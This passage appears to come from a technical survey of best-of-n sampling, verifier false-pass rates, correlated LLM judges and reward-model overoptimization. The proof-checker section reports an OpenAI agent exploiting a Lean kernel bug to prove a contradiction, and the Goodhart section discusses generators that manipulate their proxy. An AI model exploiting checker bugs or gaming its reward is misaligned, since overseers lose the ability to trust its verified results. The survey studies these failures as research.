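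These models are all old, and current ones find the tasks easy, but harder benchmarks have had the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests that exposed them. The new tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which implies that about 79% of its passing patches were correct. Tests for contest problems can do much better, because their writers design them to break wrong programs. The four bad repairs among 216 in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had passed tests of this kind, and most were heavy rewrites of the original program.

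Iyengar reanalyzed the samples from Stroebl and colleagues in 2026 and reports that the correlation between a model's accuracy and its "false-positive rate" holds up. Stroebl and colleagues used that term for one minus the precision, while Iyengar used it for f, so the new result looks at first like the reverse of the original. On HumanEval, f rises from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models.

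A strong model's mistakes can pass the check more often than a weak model's, even though a smaller share of its passes are wrong. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.10 and f = 0.015. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 100 good ones pass along with about 14 of the 900 bad ones, so 12% of passes are wrong. Now suppose a strong model has p = 0.85 and f = 0.31. Out of 1,000 attempts, the 850 good ones pass along with about 47 of the 150 bad ones, so 5% of passes are wrong. The strong model's mistakes pass far more often, presumably because they are near misses, but it makes far fewer of them.

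Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP and on CodeContests, which the original study didn't cover, and also studied reward models, which give scores. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed cutoff more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. The reward models were giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19. Pass/fail tests have no cutoff to reset, so a value of f measured before upgrading the generator is probably too low for the new one.

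### When a wrong pass does harm

So far a wrong pass has counted the same as no pass. Suppose instead that submitting acceptable work scores 1, unacceptable work scores −c, and nothing scores 0. Submitting work that passed the check is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is acceptable is above c/(1 + c). If a bug does four times as much harm as a working function does good, that threshold is 80%.

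On a single task with known rates, an answer that passes is equally likely to be correct whether it comes on the first attempt or a later one. If that chance is above the threshold, and attempts take negligible time and compute, it is best to keep sampling until an answer passes; otherwise it is better not to start. When tasks vary in difficulty, the best number of attempts is somewhere in between, because late passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a pass is less likely to be correct.

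Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with numbers estimated from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and an attempt at one is correct 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and an attempt is correct 13% of the time. The checker accepts all correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers imply that a pass on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. After one rejection, the task is probably hard (83%), so a pass on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. On the third attempt, this falls to 42%. If a wrong pass does as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when a pass would be correct more than 50% of the time, so the user should stop after two. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. At ten times as much, the threshold is 91%, which even the first attempt doesn't reach, so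 the language model isn't worth using.

Measured results were similar. Stroebl and colleagues replayed 200 stored samples per task in 1,000 random orders and recorded the average reward for each cap on attempts. With c = 4, the best cap was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even when compute was not counted against the reward. The best caps varied more between models when c, the penalty for a wrong pass, was low. Precision declined only slowly with further attempts for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best caps were much higher. The researchers could not explain why these models differed from Llama 3.1 70B, whose precision dropped quickly.

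Many learned checkers can also barely tell right answers from wrong ones on hard tasks. Bae tested nine reward models on graduate-level science questions from GPQA that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Given one right and one wrong answer, the reward models scored the right one higher between 44% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

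Bae then ran the resampling loop with some of these checkers on a slightly easier set (problems with a solve rate below 30%), at an average budget of two attempts per problem. The cutoffs were set to accept 1% or 5% of wrong answers:

| Checker and problems | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Problems solved | Problems with a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen process reward model, MATH-500 | 1% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
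| Qwen process reward model, MATH-500 | 5% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| InternLM2 reward model, MATH-500 | 5% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| ArmorRM, GPQA | 5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Only the Qwen model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, let through more right answers than wrong ones. Strict cutoffs didn't help the others, because at a false-accept rate of f = 1% the checkers accepted only 2% to 15% of correct answers. More attempts would make a false accept more likely. With f = 5%, a problem that the generator can't solve at all has a 56% chance of having a wrong answer accepted within 16 attempts.

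### Asking more judges

One remedy is to add a second checker. In the example at the start of the section, suppose that a second checker with the same t and f must also accept, and that its mistakes are independent of the first one's. For the two checkers combined, t falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and f falls from 0.02 to 0.0004. Precision rises from 32% to 96%, with about 106 attempts per pass. This improvement depends entirely on the mistakes being independent.

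With language-model judges, users more often take a majority vote. The precision ceiling depends on t/f, and Iyengar shows that going from one call to k calls lowers it if and only if f is multiplied by a larger factor than t. Reducing false accepts therefore raises the ceiling unless t falls by at least as large a factor, and increasing them doesn't lower it if t rises by at least as large a factor.

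Voting can lower the ceiling. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each fool a judge three times out of four, and that the rest fool a judge one time in 20. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that would pass most single calls. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the other 10% never do, voting leaves t unchanged, and with p = 0.4 the ceiling drops from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer passes 60% of calls, the large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the extra false accepts.

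Iyengar checked the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. The average judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% would have passed that many. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the false-accept rate f from 50.7% to 53.4% and the true-accept rate t from 93.1% to 95.5%, a proportionally larger increase in f. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, though its average barely moved, and the eight extra calls changed actual success by at most 0.3 percentage points.

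On GPQA, nine calls to the same judges cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 with 64. A user could not have predicted from the judges alone which benchmark they would help on, so it makes sense to measure t and f on a labelled sample before adding more votes.

Judges from different companies share many of their mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven developers. Each question asked how one sentence relates to another (whether the first implies it, contradicts it or neither), and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

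k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence than it seems. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on about one question in 25,000. Some of this overlap in errors may be specific to the task, since people disagree about many of these questions and the "errors" include reasonable minority readings. However, Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses. Differences in question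 difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because its false accept rate is close to zero. With f = 0, precision is 100% and the success formula reduces to 1 − (1 − tp)^n. If t and p are above zero, this approaches 1 as n grows, so the main limit is the compute needed for 1/(tp) attempts.

The advantage of a perfect checker grows as problems get harder. Suppose a generator finds a valid proof once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker, getting a pass takes a million attempts on average, and whatever passes is a valid proof. If the checker accepted one bad attempt in a million, half of the passes would be wrong. If it accepted one in 10,000, about 99% would be wrong. A checker is useful only if its false accept rate is well below the rate of correct attempts, and unit tests or judges rarely have error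 rates that low when correct attempts are very rare.

A checker whose error rate is close to zero can still accept an invalid proof. Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, relies on a small program called the kernel to check every step. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists kernel bugs that AI systems helped to find. One came to light with an OpenAI model's help, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1. In version 4.34.0 they fixed three others, which OpenAI had reported after using AI for adversarial testing. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older bug outside the kernel, since fixed, that let at least three invalid proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 count as solutions.

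*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, reports that the kernel also accepted a widely publicized AI-made disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Its claim that most flaws will go unnoticed among so many generated proofs seems too pessimistic, because a formal proof is a file that anyone can run again on a corrected kernel or on a second checker written separately by other people. Two separately written checkers are much less likely to share a bug than two language models are to share a blind spot.

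Kernel bugs show that a single rate, f, can't describe a proof checker's mistakes. A test suite lets through some fraction of an ordinary model's mistakes. A kernel bug lets through almost none of them, but a proof that exploits the bug passes every time. The rate could therefore be effectively zero for one generator and high for another that has found the bug, even if the checker has a long record of correct rejections.

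A sound checker can also accept a proof of the wrong theorem if the statement in the file is not the one the user meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, calls a successful proof of a misstated goal the most dangerous failure its developers met. Three false statements passed several rounds of AI review before a person caught them by constructing counterexamples. In each case the agent kept leaving gaps in the proof and proposing ever larger rewrites. The paper recommends that people review every target statement before proof attempts begin, and that they recheck the statement as well as the proof when attempts repeatedly fail.

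## How far can best-of-n push a reward model before quality falls?

As n grows, the answers that best-of-n selects with a reward model usually get better at first, but overoptimization can later make them worse. With a pass/fail checker, by contrast, extra attempts at one task don't change the average quality of the answers that pass.

Tracing that change requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, which is expensive if people judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then generated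 n answers to each of a set of ordinary instructions, a proxy picked the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

One large pool of answers per instruction was enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every value of n. If the proxy ranks N answers from 1 (worst) to N, the answer at rank i is the highest-ranked in a random draw of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score of best-of-n without repeating the draw many times.

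The average gold reward followed a simple formula:

R = d(a − bd).

R is the gain over a single attempt, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. When d is small, the gain grows as a·d, but as d increases, the b·d² term reduces it. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

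### The price of passing the peak

If, for illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives the number of attempts needed to reach each distance, and each attempt in this example costs ten cents.

| Attempts (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in gold reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
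| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | $0.40 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | $1 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | $15 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | $100 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | $6,000 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 | $100,000 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 | $2.4 million |

Almost anyone can afford the $15 it takes to pass the peak, but drawing enough answers to lose the whole gain costs $2.4 million for a single final answer, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Overshooting the peak by a moderate factor mostly wastes money, since quality falls slowly at first. A user who draws 1,000 answers instead of 150 loses 5% of the gain, and losing half of it takes about 314,000 answers.

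This comfort depends on a and b. The peak is at d = a/2b and the return to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. Since n is roughly e raised to the divergence plus one, the number of attempts at break-even is about the fourth power of the number at the peak, divided by 20. With b = 0.5, the peak comes at about six attempts and the gain is gone after 150. With b = 0.125, the peak itself moves out to 24 million. So with a poor reward model, sampling alone can do serious damage for $15. (The last two rows of the table also lie beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.)

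OpenAI concluded that best-of-n is practical only for small amounts of optimization. Small amounts can still help. In WebGPT, OpenAI's early web-browsing question answerer, best-of-4 significantly improved human preference, and best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it chose a tornado, at −0.34, and from 30,000 it chose a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge, at 0.55. Their curves measure the disagreement between two reward models and don't include any mistakes the gold model makes about what people want.

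### Better proxies and more data

Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The harmful coefficient b fell as the proxy grew, and larger proxies reached better gold scores. A developer can therefore estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data made a substantial difference, but making four passes over the same data had no effect.

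With the same 12-million-parameter proxy, gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter generator as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger generator gained less from selection because its first answers were already better. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that generator size matters little. It is consistent with Iyengar's finding that many reward models score a larger model's answers higher whether they are right or wrong. Best-of-n compares answers from one generator, so a bonus that all of them receive doesn't change which one is selected.

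### Why the curve bends

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly. Suppose that the score is quality plus an independent error, that both follow normal distributions and that both average zero. Among answers with score x, the average quality is then

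x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variances of quality and noise are equal, quality rises on average by half as much as the score, so the sample that best-of-n selects tends to be worse than its score suggests. But quality still rises with the score at every level, so this kind of noise can explain a smaller improvement than expected, but not a decline in quality.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism causes most of the fall, and so most of b, while noise accounts for the gap between a and the steeper slope of the proxy score.

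In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length doesn't make answers informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a generator that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do that, and warned that their laws may break down for models that can. Current models are far more capable, so the warning is more relevant now.

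Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make the connection to n exact. Let u be the share of answers that score below a given one, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that level. The winner's u has the density n·u^(n−1) used earlier to calculate the divergence, so the expected quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The highest-scoring answer comes from the top 1% of the reward model's scores about 4% of the time when n = 4 and 47% of the time when n = 64. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well but is unreliable within its top 1% will therefore look fine at n = 4 and may fail badly at n = 64. Tests of average ranking accuracy can easily miss this fault, because few ordinary answers score that high.

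Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q(u). If quality rises and then falls along the score range, best-of-n has at most one peak, and a user can stop at the first decline. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a stronger theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, that true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. This is too broad, because Q(u) = u − u^10 + u^1000 gives V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 1000), which is 0.52 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 at n = 100 and rises above 0.99 at n = 1 million, and so has two turning points.

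### Errors with heavy tails

The quality of the highest-scoring answers depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Suppose good answers have quality 1, bad ones have quality 0, and the score is quality plus an independent error. To score 10, a good answer needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

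| Error distribution | At a score of 5 | At a score of 10 | At a score of 100 | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 | 13,000 | over 10^43 | rises to the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off above average |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 | returns to average |

A very high score is strong evidence of quality when the reward model's errors are normally distributed, but almost no evidence when they follow a power law, because an error of 100 is then almost as likely as one of 99. The last column follows from a theorem by Gui and colleagues for bounded quality. In the power-law case, quality peaks at a moderate n, and the benefit of selection then disappears as n grows.

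Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a cutoff on the score, as in rejection sampling. As the cutoff rises, the average quality of accepted outputs goes back to that of an unselected output. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- The error is independent of the quality.
- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. (A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential.)
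- The tail of the quality distribution is lighter than that of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the cutoff, and quality has a finite average.

If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound. Quality can also do worse than return to average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if quality and error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

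The title of the paper by Kwa and colleagues refers to a result about training. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original, yet be no better in quality. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. For these rewards, the expected top score among n attempts grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Even with θ = 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises this bound only about fourfold. The bound limits how much the score can be inflated, but it doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring attempt is good.

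Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. They also ran an optimization method that searches directly for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored well above average, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e^−1340. Best-of-n would need more than 10^580 samples to come across it, so high-scoring nonsense can exist that best-of-n is very unlikely to find.

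Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause a fall in quality, so light tails do not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that lead the proxy to overrate a text may also make it bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

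Dependence is enough on its own to make quality fall, even with normal errors. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors vary most for the worst answers, the highest scores eventually come from those answers, and best-of-n ends up below a random pick. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at about

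n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000, while increasing it to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. The formula is a first approximation that ignores how common right answers are, but it shows why a small change in a reward model can move the peak so far. It also separates two skills that a single accuracy figure combines. The benefit of a second attempt depends on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, while results at large n depend on the extreme scores.

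### The curve in newer reward models

Later experiments reproduce the rise and fall, but not in every run. Khalaf and colleagues drew 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a larger reward model. In some runs the true reward peaked and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics rising and then falling as n grows.

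Yano and colleagues applied six highly ranked reward models to the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that causes quality to fall. Accuracy often climbed more slowly than coverage, and in some settings it levelled off or dropped.

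Quality holds up better at small n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model there, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1. They included the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, with a loss of 7.6 points at n = 32, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

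The same researchers ran a longer test on mathematics, with 256 answers per problem and four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear fall. When they scored the answer without the question, accuracy with one of them, Tulu, peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. Hiding the question while keeping the conversation format did not reproduce this fall, so the unusual format of the answer-only input may have caused it. A reward model that works well can therefore fail after a seemingly minor change in its input.

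A curve that is still rising at n = 256 may also fall later. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the curve kept rising up to n = 512 when errors came from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), although their theory implies that it must eventually fall.

### How much selection the data can support

A proxy learns from comparisons, so their number limits how much useful selection it can guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the rule for data that was missing in 2022. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain scales as

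√(min(log M, K)).

In their model, there are many possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. An uninformed policy picks a relevant response without knowing anything about the rewards. An informed one has seen the M comparisons and may move up to K nats away from the uninformed one. Its gain over the uninformed policy is at most

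σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof for the budget starts from a standard inequality in information theory, t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, which holds for every positive t. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right side, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so picking one of the others is no better on average than a blind choice. At best, the policy finds the top response among the roughly 2pM relevant ones in the data. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and setting m = 2pM gives the limit.

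A simple way to come close to these limits is to take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and choose the highest-ranked relevant response that the budget allows. The gain has the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM), so for large M the limit is at most about √2 times this gain. The same scaling holds when the comparisons are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the 2022 design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

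For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The logarithm is well supported, but the square root is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. When added noise flipped about a third of the labels, the line in log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the line in √(log M). With noiseless labels, the line in √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin.

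Adding data therefore brings gains very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling it would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget misses possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-n, where n is roughly e raised to K + 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The rule doesn't give a precise n, however, because nobody has measured p for a real reward model, and the theory's upper and lower limits imply budgets that differ by up to a factor of two. Doubling the budget roughly squares n, so with 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the suggested n could be anywhere from about 2,000 to about 1.6 million.

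The new law agrees with the 2022 one that the gain first grows in proportion to the distance d, which equals √K. It also explains why the growth has to end, because beyond log M the comparisons contain no further information about which answer is best. It doesn't explain why quality then falls, because the proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected reward given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, choosing the top score can never lower expected quality, so exceeding the budget wastes attempts and the gain only levels off. Trained reward models are not calibrated like that at the top of their range, and the coefficient b in the 2022 law measures the resulting loss of quality.

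## Can a different selection rule make extra samples harmless?

Raising n in best-of-n makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer, but it also pushes the selection towards the top scores, where a reward model may be least reliable. A different selection rule could draw as many answers as the budget allows while limiting how much the top scores influence the choice.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure both effects for a single prompt. They compare best-of-n with a better source of answers, the *comparator*, such as one that gives only correct answers. The *regret* is the comparator's average true quality minus that of best-of-n. If quality and scores lie between 0 and R, the regret depends mainly on two numbers:

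- ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary answers.
- C measures how far the comparator is from the generator. For each answer, divide the comparator's probability of giving it by the generator's, then average this ratio over the comparator's answers. If the comparator gives only the generator's correct answers, in the same proportions, every ratio is 1/p, so C = 1/p, where p is the correct rate. (Huang and colleagues call C "coverage", but it is not the probability that earlier sections call coverage.)

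Once n is larger than about C·ln(R/ε), the regret is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term shrinks because good answers become more likely to appear. If the comparator gives an answer M times as often as the generator, imitating that answer takes on the order of M attempts. This ratio averages C over the comparator's answers, so at most a share C/M of them can have a ratio above M. With n attempts, best-of-n therefore misses roughly a share C/n of the comparator's answers, and each miss loses at most R. The logarithm appears because making the remaining chance of failure small takes extra attempts.

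The second term grows because selection favors answers that the reward model misjudges. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because the answer has to be one of the n draws. Let w be the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability, and Δ the reward model's error on it. The average error among selected answers is the average of w·|Δ| over ordinary answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) · ε. The average of w² over ordinary answers equals the average of w over selected ones, which is at most n, so the average error is at most ε√n.

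To find the best n, write A for R·C·ln(R/ε) and set the derivative of A/n + ε√n to zero. This gives

n = (2A/ε)^(2/3),

where the bound is about 1.9·(A·ε²)^(1/3). To get a feel for the sizes, ignore the logarithm and the unknown constants, and take R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01. The best n is then about 160, with a bound of 0.19. At n = 16 the bound is 0.67, and at n = 10,000 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because quality cannot exceed 1.

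Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot do much better than this in the worst case. For any n, there are problems with a modest C on which its regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms, so even a user who knew C and ε could not choose an n that avoids it. On other problems, the regret grows as ε√n. The lowest regret that any rule based on sampling and scoring can guarantee is smaller, about ε√C. If a better reward model cut ε by a factor of 1,000, this best achievable guarantee would improve 1,000-fold, but the one for best-of-n would improve only 100-fold.

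This disadvantage largely disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Every ratio is then 1/p, and the first term falls like e^(−np), which is close to the chance that n attempts all fail. About ln(R/ε)/p attempts are enough for best-of-n to come within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

### A cap on how far selection can go

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose is called InferenceTimePessimism. It has two settings: the number of attempts n, and a caution parameter β. It works as follows:

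1. Draw n answers from the generator and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ)/β over the n answers is exactly 1. This is the normalizing constant.
3. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, score − λ)/β, so that answers scoring below λ get zero.
4. Go through a second batch of n answers, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest possible weight. Return the first one accepted, or one further ordinary answer if none is.

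Suppose the first batch has four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5. The top two scores exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3, and dividing by β gives them weights of 1 and 3, so the average weight over the four answers is 1. Dividing the weights by M, which is 5, gives the probability of passing, which is 0.6 for an answer scoring 0.8 and 0.2 for one scoring 0.6. Answers scoring 0.2 or 0.4 never pass. With β = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.6 and only an answer scoring 0.8 can pass. With β = 0.5, the threshold falls to zero and answers with any of the four scores can pass.

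An answer's weight is approximately the factor by which the procedure changes its probability. The threshold is at least the average score minus β, so the weight is at most R/β + 1. In best-of-n, the corresponding limit is n, which rises with every extra attempt. With this procedure, extra attempts leave the limit unchanged and only make the estimate of λ more accurate and an acceptance more likely.

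For every sufficiently large n, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The term βC is the loss from being too cautious, and ε²/β is the loss from trusting the reward model too much. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, which matches the limit for any rule. This takes about R√C/ε attempts, or around 320 in the example above, again ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about twice the best n for best-of-n.

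The guarantee sets a lower bound on quality, so quality that starts above the bound can still fall as n grows. With a poor reward model, the bound may be lower than the quality of a single attempt.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the generator alone, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem.

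| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n, n = 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The new method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model, but plain best-of-n did slightly better with the two largest. The comparison also favours the new method, since the researchers chose the best β for it but left n at 8,192. Many of the differences in their wider tests, which included MATH and a general-knowledge benchmark, were not statistically significant. They suspect this is because all the tasks had right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well on such tasks.

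### Average quality or win rate?

A year later, Adam Block, one of the same researchers, co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block judge a method by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the generator, with ties counting half. They also use pairs to measure the reward model's error, δ, which is how often it puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order.

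Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as probable, so the reward model misjudges the winner's comparisons at most n·δ of the time. The regret in win rate is at most a constant times

n·δ·ln(1/δ) + E.

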